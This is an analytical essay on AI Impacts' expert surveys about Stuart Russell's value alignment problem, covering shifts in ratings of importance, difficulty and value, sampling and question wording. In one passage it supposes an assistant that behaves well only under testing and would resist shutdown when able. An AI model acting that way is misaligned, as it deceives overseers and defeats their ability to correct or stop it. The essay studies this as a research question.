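No change in sampling could make the rounds fully comparable, because the top option on the importance question and every option on the value-today and difficulty questions compare Russell's problem with other problems in AI, which changed between rounds. In 2016, a researcher might have compared it with getting a machine to translate well or hold a conversation. By October 2023, these had become much easier, and false information produced by AI had become a pressing concern. A respondent whose view of Russell's problem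 stayed the same could therefore have rated it higher or lower than before. Comparisons across rounds are safest for the two "no" options and for "moderately important" and "very important", which do not mention other problems.

None of these effects alone could explain an eight-point fall, but a few of them together could. The fall is probably a real difference between the two groups of respondents, but it is weak evidence that individual researchers came to see the problem as less important in the 14 months between the surveys. The evidence for the rise from 2016 to 2022 is stronger, because the top option gained twice as many points as it later lost and AI Impacts drew both samples from the same two conferences.

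### New people or changed minds?

Even if researchers as a group really did come to rate the problem as more important, individual researchers may not have changed their minds. New researchers could have replaced earlier ones, and there is good evidence that the field's membership did largely change.

AI Impacts contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022, which was half of its 2022 pool. The pool had therefore grown about fivefold, to around 8,500. Even if every author from 2015 had still been publishing at these conferences in 2021, they would have made up only 19% of the authors.

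This limits how much of the rise could come from established researchers changing their minds. Even if all of that 19% had come to see Russell's problem as very important or higher, about 48% of newer authors would have had to agree for the total to reach 58%. In 2016, 39% of all respondents held that view. The true figure for newer authors must be higher still, because many authors from 2015 had surely stopped publishing there or not changed their minds. The calculation assumes that old and new authors were equally likely to reply. Some newer authors may also have changed their minds since 2016, for instance as students, before publishing at either conference.

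Grace and colleagues report that respondents had spent a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. A typical participant in October 2023 would therefore have started in that area around 2018, two years after the first survey.

The newcomers do not seem to have been unusually interested in the future of AI. The share of respondents who said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach human level was 8% in 2016 and 7.6% in 2023, and an influx of especially interested people should have raised it. The countries where respondents had studied changed only modestly. Among those whose region is known, the share with an undergraduate degree from Asia was about 33% in 2016 and 39% among people who answered the main forecasting question in 2023. Even if respondents with Asian degrees differed from everyone else by 20 points on the importance question,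 this shift would change the overall result by only about one point.

The best way to tell whether researchers changed their views or the survey reached different researchers is to ask the same people twice. AI Impacts therefore gave earlier participants their old questions again in 2022. It describes this "matched panel" on its 2022 results page but gives no results from it, and Grace and colleagues do not report any in the journal version.

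The panel would be small for this item, since fewer than 200 people rated Russell's problem in 2016 and not all of them will have replied again. But comparing each person's two answers removes lasting differences between people, so a few dozen pairs can show a shift that two separate samples of that size would miss. If the people who rated the problem in 2016 gave much the same answers in 2022, the rise would have come almost entirely from a new generation of researchers. If their ratings rose about as much as the whole field's, people who had already formed a view must have changed their minds because of arguments or events in those six years.

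### The 2024 round

AI Impacts has run the survey again since October 2023. In late July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for surveys newer than the published rounds, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Grace replied two days later that the results of a 2024 survey "should be out soon". Her post on the survey's methods, which AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025, counts 2024 as the fourth round and still describes its results as "coming soon".

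Grace also writes that the team has used almost identical questions every time, so the 2024 round very probably included the Russell item. The 2024 answers would help explain why the share choosing the top option fell. If that share was back near 20% in 2024, that would suggest that the 2023 figure came from that year's sample or question order. A share near 13% would suggest that 2022 was the unusual round, with its smaller sample and many unfinished questionnaires. As of Grace's post, the latest published ratings of Russell's problem were from October 2023.

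## How hard do they think it is compared with other problems in AI?

In October 2023, 57% of the researchers who answered the difficulty question said Russell's problem is harder or much harder than other problems in AI, and 13% said it is easier or much easier. The split was more even in 2016, when 33% chose one of the harder options and 26% chose one of the easier ones.

| How hard is the problem compared to other problems in AI? | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
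|---|---|---|---|
| Much easier | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Easier | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| As hard as other problems | 42% | 29% | 30% |
| Harder | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder | 10% | 26% | 21% |
| **Total: harder or much harder** | 33% | 57% | 57% |
| **Total: easier or much easier** | 26% | 14% | 13% |

The 2016 answers are in the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts gives the 2022 answers on its results page for that round and the 2023 answers on a separate page.

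As with importance, the rise came between 2016 and 2022. If about 167 people answered in 2016 and 270 in 2022, the margin of random error is about nine points, so the 24-point increase is too large to be explained by chance. On a scale from 1 for "much easier" to 5 for "much harder", the average answer rose from 3.10 in 2016 to 3.64 in 2022, then barely changed, at 3.62 in 2023. The share choosing "much harder" fell from 26% to 21% between 2022 and 2023, but that drop is only 1.7 times the standard error and could be due to chance.

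In 2023, 48 fewer people answered this question than the importance question. The 66 people who had just called value alignment "not a real problem" had an obvious reason to skip the difficulty question, because its scale has no option for that view. Even if all 48 had answered "much easier", 55% would still have chosen one of the harder options. Only about 38 people chose "much easier", so some of the 66 either skipped the question or gave a higher difficulty rating.

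### What "hard" can mean

AI Impacts does not define "hard" in the questionnaire, and researchers can reasonably read it in at least four ways.

A problem may be hard to state precisely. Someone who wants a robot to tidy the house cannot list everything a good job involves, such as keeping the child's drawing but not the old envelopes beside it, or leaving the half-finished jigsaw on the table. With a complete list, the robot might manage easily. Russell points to this kind of difficulty when he describes human values as "very difficult to pin down".

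Other problems are easy to state but technically hard to solve. One example from the 2023 survey is installing the electrical wiring in a new home. An electrician can specify the result and an inspector can test it, but respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do it within 17 years. The value alignment problem would be hard in this sense if people could write down exactly the right objective but did not know how to train a system to pursue it reliably.

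A solution may also be hard to check. Suppose a company trains an assistant that never resists being switched off during tests. The assistant may have the right objective, or it may have learned that resisting during a test is a bad plan. The most direct way to find out is to give it enough power to resist successfully, which is what the company wants to avoid. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a similar argument that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities because some alignment tasks are "unsafe to verify".

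Finally, the problem may have no solution. If a farmer wants all of a river's water for crops and an angler wants all of it for fish, no objective can match both people's values. Engineers could still build a system that follows a compromise. But a researcher who thinks a solution has to satisfy everyone may conclude that none exists, and the closest available answer is "much harder".

The same researcher could therefore give four different answers without changing her mind. She might, for example, compare Russell's problem with building a machine that proves new theorems.

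| How she reads "hard" | What she believes | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to state | Mathematicians can state a theorem exactly, but nobody can do the same for human values | Much harder |
| Hard to solve technically | With the right objective, ordinary training would be enough, while theorem proving needs new methods | Easier |
| Hard to check | A program can check a proof, but tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet | Harder |
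| Impossible to solve | Both problems have a good enough solution | As hard as other problems |

The 57% may therefore include people who disagree about what the obstacle is. For example, some may think better training methods would solve most of the problem, while others may think they would hardly help.

Grace writes that AI Impacts tried to catch misunderstandings by having test respondents explain aloud what they thought the questions meant as they took the survey. This works well for a confusing question, but less well for a word like "hard", because each tester may settle on one sensible meaning without noticing the others. Respondents could explain their reading of the Russell item in two comment boxes below it, but AI Impacts' results pages for 2022 and 2023 do not quote any comments on the item.

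### Harder than what?

Respondents also had to decide for themselves which "other problems in AI" to use for comparison, so two researchers who agreed about how hard Russell's problem is could give different answers. Suppose both think it will take 20 years to solve. One builds robots that fold laundry and expects to succeed in five years, so she answers "much harder". The other is trying to automate machine learning research, expects that to take 20 years as well, and answers "as hard as other problems".

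Many people probably think first of their own area, because they know it best. In another part of the survey, some respondents estimated how far their area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues calculate in the journal version that if progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. A researcher who compared Russell's problem with a typical area of AI was therefore comparing it with one that was far from finished.

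Respondents may have known much less about Russell's problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 47% said they knew the alignment problem "well" or "fairly well", and that most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. The sample was different and much smaller, but the results suggest that many of AI Impacts' respondents were comparing problems they had worked on for years with one they knew mainly from a 170-word quotation. Their inexperience could bias the rating in either direction, since they may have overlooked both obstacles and partial solutions.

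It is also unclear how many other problems Russell's must be harder than to count as "harder". A researcher who thinks it is harder than the average problem in AI can choose that answer even if she can name dozens of harder ones. The 57% therefore does not mean that most researchers consider it one of the hardest problems in the field.

A fixed list of problems would remove much of this ambiguity, because respondents would all compare the same things. *Expert Survey* (2025) uses such a list, asking researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research separately on importance and on tractability, meaning how much progress work on them is likely to bring. But a list that covers only reliability and security cannot provide the comparison AI Impacts wanted, between alignment and fields like robotics or computer vision.

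### Did the other problems get easier?

The rise after 2016 may be partly because other problems in AI came to look easier, which made Russell's problem look harder by comparison. For example, respondents in 2016 thought it would take 43 years for AI to have an even chance of routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. By 2023 the forecast was 22 years.

But the forecasts do not follow the difficulty ratings closely. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and find that the expected dates had moved later for 15. Researchers therefore did not generally think AI was progressing faster than they had expected in 2016. Many of the tasks could still have seemed closer, because a date that moves two years later over six years is still four years nearer.

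The comparison between 2022 and 2023 is more informative because the two surveys were close together. Expected dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that both surveys asked about, and so did the date for machines outdoing people at every task. If other problems had come to look easier to respondents while their view of Russell's problem stayed the same, more of them should have called it harder than other problems in AI, but the share stayed at 57%. Perhaps Russell's problem had also started to look easier, or perhaps people answer the difficulty question from a general impression that changes slowly.

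### What respondents thought was far away in 2023

The task forecasts are the best available evidence of what researchers found hard in 2023. AI Impacts counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to try. In respondents' combined forecast, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues list the six exceptions in the preprint.

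| Task for AI | Years until an even chance |
|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 19 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Replicate a published machine learning study | 12 |
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |

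Each respondent forecast only four tasks, so only about one in ten of those who rated Russell's problem also forecast any particular task in the table. AI Impacts assigned the tasks at random, so it is reasonable to treat the forecasts as the views of the whole sample. Forecasts are an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, because a problem can also stay unsolved for a long time if few people work on it.

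The first task in the table requires an AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans" from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening within 27 years, or by about 2050. That is three years later than their even-chance date for machines outdoing people at everything.

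*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it 30%.

The 27-year figure in the 2023 survey was also the midpoint of a wide range. If experts disagree this much about well-defined mathematical problems, their ratings of Russell's vaguer problem also deserve caution, and could be too high or too low.

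### What faster progress does to the rating

People who rated the difficulty of Russell's problem in 2023 were comparing it with other AI problems at the time. Anyone who used mathematical research as the standard for a hard problem would have reason to answer differently once AI became better at mathematical research.

Researchers could give Russell's problem a higher rating today even if it had not become harder and was not especially hard to begin with, because they are comparing it with other problems. Suppose a researcher in 2023 expected it to take 30 years to solve and a typical other problem to take 20. By her estimate, Russell's problem was 1.5 times as hard, so she answered "harder". If rapid progress then leads her to cut these estimates to 15 years and five years, Russell's problem becomes three times as hard by the same measure. She may switch to "much harder", although she expects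 a solution in half the time.

Progress on other problems also eases some kinds of difficulty more than others. AI that is better at mathematics or machine learning research may help find better training methods, which should encourage researchers who rated Russell's problem "harder" because nobody knew how to train a system to pursue a given objective. It helps much less with the concerns of those who chose "harder" because people cannot say exactly what they value, or cannot safely test whether a powerful system shares their values.

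## Why do few rate work on it above other work?

The value researchers place on working on Russell's problem has risen with every round of the survey, but it started very low. In 2016, 63% said such work was less valuable than work on other problems in AI, and only 8% said it was more valuable. By October 2023, 30% said it was less valuable and 31% said it was more valuable.

| Value of work on the problem today, relative to other AI problems | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
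|---|---|---|---|
| Much less valuable | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Less valuable | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% | 39% |
| More valuable | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% | 9% |
| **Total: less or much less valuable** | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| **Total: more or much more valuable** | 8% | 27% | 31% |

The 2016 column comes from the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, and the 2022 and 2023 columns come from AI Impacts' pages on those survey rounds. In 2016, about two people (1.4%) answered "much more valuable".

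Most of the change came before 2022. The share choosing one of the "more valuable" options rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022, with a margin of error of about seven points. Its rise from 27% to 31% between 2022 and 2023 is small enough to be chance. But the share choosing one of the "less valuable" options fell from 40% to 30% over the same period, which is about three times the standard error and so unlikely to be chance. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "as valuable as other problems", the average answer was 2.24 in 2016, 2.85 in 2022 and 3.02 in 2023.

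In 2023, however, the share of respondents who rated the problem among the most important in the field fell from 21% to 13%. Part of that fall may have occurred because the 2023 respondents held milder opinions. But in that case they should also have chosen "more valuable" and "much more valuable" less often, and they chose both slightly more often.

### How large is the gap?

In 2023, 54% of respondents rated the problem very important or higher, but only 31% rated work on it above work on other problems. Almost the same people answered both questions, so at least 23% of them, or about 300 people, considered the problem at least very important without rating work on it above other work. The gap was 31 percentage points in both 2016 and 2022, although both ratings rose steeply between those years, and it narrowed to 23 points in 2023.

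In the journal version, Grace and colleagues note that participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on this problem than on others, but they offer no explanation. The totals do not require anyone to have contradicted themselves. Here is one way in which the 2023 respondents could have combined their answers:

| | More valuable | As valuable | Less valuable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
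| Very important or higher | 31% | 23% | 0% | 54% |
| Moderately important | 0% | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| Not important or not real | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| **Total** | 31% | 39% | 30% | 100% |

Only the totals come from actual answers. In this arrangement, everyone who calls the problem very important thinks work on it is at least as valuable as other work, and everyone who dismisses the problem thinks such work is less valuable. Some respondents surely didn't fit this pattern.

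The gap also depends on which importance ratings count as high. Only 13% chose the top importance option, and more than twice as many rated work on the problem above other work. That second standard is easier to meet, though, because the work only has to rate above work on a typical problem.

### Is it too early to start?

Because the question includes the word "today", respondents may have answered it partly as a question about timing. An early commentator on the 2016 results charitably took them to mean that researchers thought badly aligned goals could become a major problem but saw little point in working on it yet. That position is reasonable if nobody knows what the dangerous systems will look like, since a method designed for the wrong kind of system may be useless.

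A rough test using respondents' own forecasts suggests that timing isn't the main reason for the low ratings. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task within about 45 years in 2016, 38 years in 2022 and 24 years in 2023. If timing were the main reason, ratings of the value of working on the problem should have risen most between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast wait shortened by 14 years. Instead, the share choosing one of the "more valuable" options rose 19 points between 2016 and 2022, and four points between 2022 and 2023.

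The 2023 answers, taken alone, fit a timing explanation better. A shorter wait should make work on a problem look less premature without making the problem more important. In 2023, fewer people called the work less valuable than other work, while the average importance rating hardly moved. So timing may account for some of the latest change, but something else must have caused most of the earlier one. Concern about the near future may have grown since then. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

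A distant danger is also a poor reason to wait if the problem is slow to solve. Suppose a researcher in 2023 expects human-level machines in 24 years and thinks Russell's problem will take 30. To finish in time, the field should have started six years earlier. Waiting makes sense only for someone who expects a much quicker solution, or who thinks later researchers will make much faster progress because they will have better tools and real systems to study. The combined forecast in 2023 also included a 10% chance of such machines by 2027, which would leave very little time to wait.

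### Agreeing without acting

The commentator on the 2016 results also suggested, less charitably, that people can accept every step of an argument and still carry on as before, because changing course would be a lot of work and might look strange. For example, someone may agree that the money they spend on luxuries could buy necessities for the poor, but still buy the luxuries.

The commentator multiplied three shares from the survey to show the size of the discrepancy. About 50% of researchers gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, about 40% thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, and 70% considered Russell's problem at least moderately important. The product is 14%, but only 5% placed the problem among the field's most important, and only 1.4% thought work on it much more valuable than other work.

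This calculation is weaker than it looks, partly because it assumes that the three opinions are unrelated, which the commentator acknowledged being unable to check without individual answers. Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years thinks it will probably take longer, and can sensibly spend those years on something else. Fear of looking strange should have had little direct effect on the answers, because Grace and colleagues kept them confidential. But it could have affected them indirectly if researchers judged a topic's value partly by whether they could publish on it and find collaborators.

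The same answers came up in an online discussion of machine learning culture before AI Impacts repeated the survey. An overview of the field had reported that safety and value alignment had a bad reputation among researchers. A reader pointed out that this seemed to conflict with the 2016 survey, and asked whether the respondents might just have been agreeable. A co-author of the overview replied that accepting Russell's argument is quite different from thinking that people should be working now to prevent a catastrophe. The co-author added that more than 60% had treated the problem as a low present concern on the value-today question.

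The writer was right that the importance answers are poor evidence of support for working on the problem now. In 2016, most respondents rated that work as less valuable than work on other problems in AI. But this need not mean they had little concern, since a problem can be slightly below average in a field full of valuable ones. The reader had a point too, because if 70% of respondents call a topic at least moderately important in confidence, most of them don't privately think it is nonsense. Both descriptions could be accurate if researchers were more dismissive in public than in private. The reply is also weaker now, because the share who rated the work below other work had fallen to 40% by 2022 and 30% by 2023.

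### Too hard, or too crowded?

Researchers might also doubt that anyone can make progress. This is plausible, since more than half of those who answered the difficulty question in 2023 called the problem harder than others. But the changes over time are evidence against this explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, the share calling the problem harder rose by 24 points, while the share rating work on it more valuable also rose, by 19 points. Difficulty could still put some individuals off.

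The state of the research may have put people off. In 2020, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that practitioners "by and large ignore" the alignment problem, partly because the literature defines misalignment too broadly. A researcher who agreed could consider Russell's problem very important and still see little value in working on it until someone had stated it better.

Some people call a problem important only if they see a way to make progress on it. A contributor to *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the view that a problem is important because "you have a reasonable attack", not because of its consequences. Respondents who used this standard and thought the problem hopeless would have given low ratings on both questions, so they cannot have produced the gap between the two ratings. The discussion also includes the opposite judgement,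 that it "seems crazy" not to count Russell's problem among the most important in the field.

A less likely explanation is that many respondents thought enough people were already working on the problem. In 2023, 70% of those asked a separate question about safety research wanted society to prioritize it more. The value-today rating also kept rising, but it should have fallen if more respondents had come to think the problem had enough people. This evidence is indirect, because that question's definition of safety research includes work on interpretability and public policy. Someone could want more of that work and still think Russell's problem has enough people.

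Others may doubt that more work would help, even if few people are doing it. In the LessWrong discussion, one objection to more safety research is that people might use it to lobby for bad policies without making AI safer.

### How both ratings can be right

A rule of thumb from effective altruism, a movement concerned with finding the most useful ways to do good, combines several of these considerations:

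value of one more researcher = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the benefit of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase the total effort, so it falls as more people join.

Suppose solving Russell's problem is worth 100 units and 500 people work on it. One more person increases the effort by 0.2%. If each extra 1% of effort solves 0.1% of the problem, that person solves 0.02% of it, which is worth 0.02 units. The table compares this with a typical problem and three variations. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

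| | Importance | Solved by 1% more effort | People at work | Value of one more person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem | 100 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.02 |
| A typical other problem | 20 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Russell's problem, with a better method | 100 | 0.3% | 500 | 0.06 |
| Russell's problem, with more people | 100 | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.005 |
| Russell's problem, if half of today's work becomes obsolete | 100 | 0.05% | 500 | 0.01 |

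In the first two rows, Russell's problem is five times as important and twice as neglected, but progress on it is a tenth as fast, so one more researcher would add equal value on either problem. Someone with these estimates should answer "very important" and "as valuable as other problems". A better method would change the second answer to "more valuable" without making the problem more important. That could partly explain what happened after 2016, if researchers began to see ways of working on alignment using the systems they already had.

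A difficult problem can still be tractable, meaning that more work on it brings progress. A problem may need a century of work, with every extra year bringing progress, while an easier one may see no progress until a new kind of chip arrives. A researcher can therefore consistently answer both "much harder" and "much more valuable".

### Is "as valuable" a low rating?

Researchers mostly choose their own topics and presumably think them worthwhile. If a computer vision researcher compares Russell's problem with computer vision, "as valuable as other problems" is a high rating. The share of respondents who rated work on Russell's problem at least as valuable as other work rose from 36% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

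To see how much the comparison matters, suppose a field has five equally large areas, and everyone rates their own area's main problem "more valuable" and the other four "less valuable". Then 20% of researchers would rate each problem "more valuable" and 80% would rate it "less valuable". By that standard, the 31% and 30% for Russell's problem would be remarkably good. Real researchers are less partisan, and AI Impacts has not published the same rating for any other problem in AI, so nobody can say whether 31% is high or low for the field.

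Researchers' loyalty to their own areas would help explain why "as valuable" was the most common answer in 2023, but it does less to explain the change since 2016, because they had their own areas then too.

The importance rating may instead be the misleading one. Respondents can call any number of problems "very important", while the value-today question makes them choose. Overrating importance in this way would produce a gap in every round, as the survey found. But if respondents overrated it equally each time and nothing else mattered, the gap should have stayed at 31 points in 2023, and it fell to 23.

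### What the individual answers could settle

Grace and colleagues report each question of the Russell item separately, so their results do not show how individuals combined their answers. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, and cross-tabulating importance and difficulty against the value of working on the problem today would help separate the explanations. About 714 people rated the problem very important or higher in 2023, which is enough to compare subgroups.

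| If the main reason for the gap is that ... | then among people who call the problem very important ... |
|---|---|
| the danger is far off | those who expect human-level AI later should value the work less |
| the problem is too hard | those who answer "much harder" should value the work less than those who answer "as hard" |
| people compare it with their own area | "as valuable" should be the usual answer, whatever their forecasts |
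| the importance rating is generous | the value ratings should be little higher than among those who answer "moderately important" |

None of these comparisons can test whether people think the problem already has enough researchers, although respondents' written comments might help.

AI Impacts assigned its questions in a way that also allows an experiment on timing. In 2023, about two thirds of respondents forecast when machines would outdo people at every task (the combined forecast was 2047), and the rest forecast when machines could take over every occupation (2116). The team drew these groups at random, as Grace explains, so of the people who rated the value of working on the problem today, about 910 should have come from the first group and 410 from the second. If having a distant date in mind makes the work seem premature, the second group should have rated it lower, and samples of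 this size could reveal a difference of about five percentage points.

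## How far does the wording produce the answers?

Nobody has measured how much the wording of the Russell item affects the answers. A direct test would give different versions of the item to random groups of researchers and compare their replies. Grace and colleagues did this for other parts of ESPAI, but they describe no randomised variant of the Russell item in the preprint or journal version of their paper. The size of any framing effect (a change in answers caused only by a question's wording) therefore has to be estimated from other evidence.

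Only some of the results could survive a large framing effect. In 2023, 86% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, and that would still be a majority view unless the wording added more than 36 points. A smaller majority, 54%, called it very important or higher, and an effect of five points would remove it.

### A low bar

A researcher can reject much of Russell's argument and still truthfully answer "very important", because the importance question is whether the argument "points at" an important problem. For example, a cyclist might argue that a junction is dangerous because drivers hate cyclists. A road engineer could think this is nonsense and still agree that the argument points at an important problem, because a hedge blocks the view there.

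The best evidence of how much the wording matters comes from interviews. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* contains the first 11 interviews. Gates recruited these interviewees by cold email, paid them, and spoke to each for 40 to 60 minutes. Gates put two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous because they will not optimise exactly what their designers intended. The other was that they will be dangerous because they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Interviewees were split on whether each argument was valid.

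A few months later, 82% of ESPAI respondents said that Russell's argument, which combines much the same two ideas, points at a problem that is at least moderately important. AI Impacts had drawn these respondents from authors at the same two conferences in the same year. The comparison is rough because Gates's versions include the claim of danger, the interviewees had time to think of objections, and someone had to sort their spoken answers into categories. But a gap this wide suggests that many of that 82% would not have called the argument valid.

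In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts also presents an argument about the intelligence explosion, attributes it only to "some people", and asks respondents how likely it is to be "broadly correct". Two of the five possible answers are on the unlikely side, two are on the likely side, and "about even chance" is in the middle. The median answer was "about even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This argument differs from the one about value alignment, so respondents' lower enthusiasm for it may have nothing to do with wording. Still, someone who gives an argument an even chance of being correct could easily say that it points at an important problem.

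### How the result changes in retelling

In the 2016 survey, 70% of the researchers said that Russell's argument about why advanced AI might pose a risk points at a problem of at least moderate importance. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* that 70% agreed with Russell's broad argument, but AI Impacts never asked them whether they agreed. Gates's interviews suggest that the share who agreed could have been much lower.

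In its own summary of that round, AI Impacts goes further than Ord, saying that researchers accept the premises of AI safety arguments as well as the conclusions.

The name of the problem has also changed. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues put the results under the heading "How worthy and hard is the alignment problem?" and wrote that a majority considered the alignment problem very important or higher. In the journal version, they changed the heading to "Russell's Description of a Key Concern with Highly Advanced AI". The new heading is more accurate because respondents read a description and never saw the term "alignment problem". Researchers who work on chatbots may use that term for getting a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and they might have rated that problem differently.

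In both versions, Grace and colleagues sum up the argument with its final line, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". That is the easiest part to accept, because anyone who has written a computer program has seen a machine do exactly what it was told. The summary omits a claim about machines seeking resources and protecting their own existence, which respondents also had to weigh.

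### Three ways to say yes

The importance question has three "yes" answers and two "no" answers, and the middle of the five is "Yes, a moderately important problem". Many people take the middle of a scale to be the normal or safe answer. In a 1985 German experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched. When the highest answer on the scale was "more than two and a half hours" a day, 16% chose it. When the scale started at "up to two and a half hours" and went higher, 38% reported watching more than that. People should know their own television habits better than the importance of a problem they have just read about.

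The middle answer to the importance question is "moderately important", whereas on a balanced scale it would be neutral. In 2023, 32% of respondents chose it, and nobody knows how many of them would have chosen "neither important nor unimportant" if they could. If all of them had, and the other respondents had kept their answers, the share on the "yes" side would have been 54% instead of 86%. The scale also has no answer for someone who thinks the problem is slightly important, so that person has to choose between "not an important problem" and "moderately important".

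Acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with the statements they are given, would bias answers in the same direction. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an experiment in which about 60% of one group of Americans agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57% of another randomly chosen group agreed with the opposite statement. Without any bias towards agreeing, the two figures could not add up to much more than 100%, but they add up to 117%, a surplus of about eight points per statement. An effect of that size would lower the 86% to 78%. It may well be smaller among researchers, since acquiescence tends to be weaker in people with more education.

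Neither effect explains much of the 54%, because someone who wants to agree or pick a safe answer can choose "moderately important" rather than a higher rating.

The other two questions in the Russell item also limit how much the scale can explain, since both have two answers on each side of a neutral middle. Respondents divided almost evenly, 31% to 30%, on whether work on the problem is more or less valuable than other work. If they had just been agreeing with anything that favoured Russell, they should have rated it as more valuable. On the difficulty question, 57% chose "harder" or "much harder" and 13% chose one of the easier answers, so researchers can give lopsided answers on a balanced scale too.

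These two questions have a different flaw: they assume the problem is real. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about 66 people how valuable it is to work on the problem just after they had said it was not a real one. They would naturally answer "much less valuable". If all 66 chose one of the "less valuable" answers, removing them would lower the share of those answers from 30% to 26% and raise the "more valuable" share from 31% to 33%. So this flaw slightly lowers the rating for value today but cannot by itself explain why it is low.

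### Russell's name, and no reply to him

The item introduces the argument as Stuart Russell's summary. Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook for decades, and many respondents will have studied from it. A respondent with no firm opinion may reason that Russell knows the subject and is unlikely to worry without good reason.

It can be reasonable to defer to Russell, but part of the rating then measures his reputation. His name probably raises the ratings on average, though it doesn't affect respondents who have never heard of him and could lower the ratings of those who see him as a campaigner.

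The name matters most for people who are new to the topic, and in 2022 many researchers were. Of the researchers Gates interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

There is no good test of how much the name matters. Gates and a colleague, Collin Burns, later had researchers rate several texts about AI risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seems important but thought they would probably not have the time, money or access to researchers to do this.

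Respondents also see no counterargument. Schuman and Presser found in several experiments that adding a substantive counterargument to a question shifted opinion by roughly ten points. The researchers Gates interviewed had no trouble coming up with objections of their own:

- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI.
- They will test systems before release and add safeguards.
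- They will not design an objective that causes the problem.
- Perfect alignment is unnecessary.
- People are misaligned with one another too, so the danger from machines is no worse than one the world already lives with.

Survey respondents could have thought of the same objections, but they had less time. A typical respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey. A short rebuttal next to Russell's passage would have shown every respondent these objections.

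An argument could change many of these researchers' opinions. When Gates asked 58 of the interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, 24 (41%) said yes. The share is probably lower for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds. Five to six months later, 51% of those who responded to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. A 170-word quotation should have a weaker effect than a long conversation, but respondents read it seconds before they answer.

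Interviewees who agreed with the arguments were not often interested in working on alignment. Of 55 interviewees who discussed whether they might work on it, 13 were potentially interested, although Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments. Most of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested often said that the problem was not theirs to solve, or that they would need to see examples of it in current systems. This fits the survey's finding that researchers more readily call the problem important than rate work on it above other work.

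### What researchers like and dislike in such texts

The study by Gates and Burns is the only one here that tested Russell's own words on researchers outside ESPAI. They randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021, and 28 of them rated eight introductions to AI safety. One was *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the full comment that AI Impacts quoted from. Participants scored each text or talk from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

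Russell's comment ranked in the middle. A series of posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest on all three measures. On agreement, Russell was grouped with Gates, Sam Bowman and John Schulman, just behind Steinhardt and ahead of longer cases for concern by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. On informativeness, Russell was in the second-lowest group.

The sample is too small to separate texts with similar ratings. One reader calculated that even the difference in liking between Steinhardt (5.7) and Gates (5.4) would arise by chance 29% of the time if the true averages were equal. Gates explains in the comments on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* that the same people read all the texts in a set order, with Russell and Bowman first, and could see who had written each one. They could also easily work out that Gates and Burns supported work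 on AI safety. If AI Impacts had quoted Carlsmith instead of Russell, the ratings would probably have been lower, but the study cannot show by how much.

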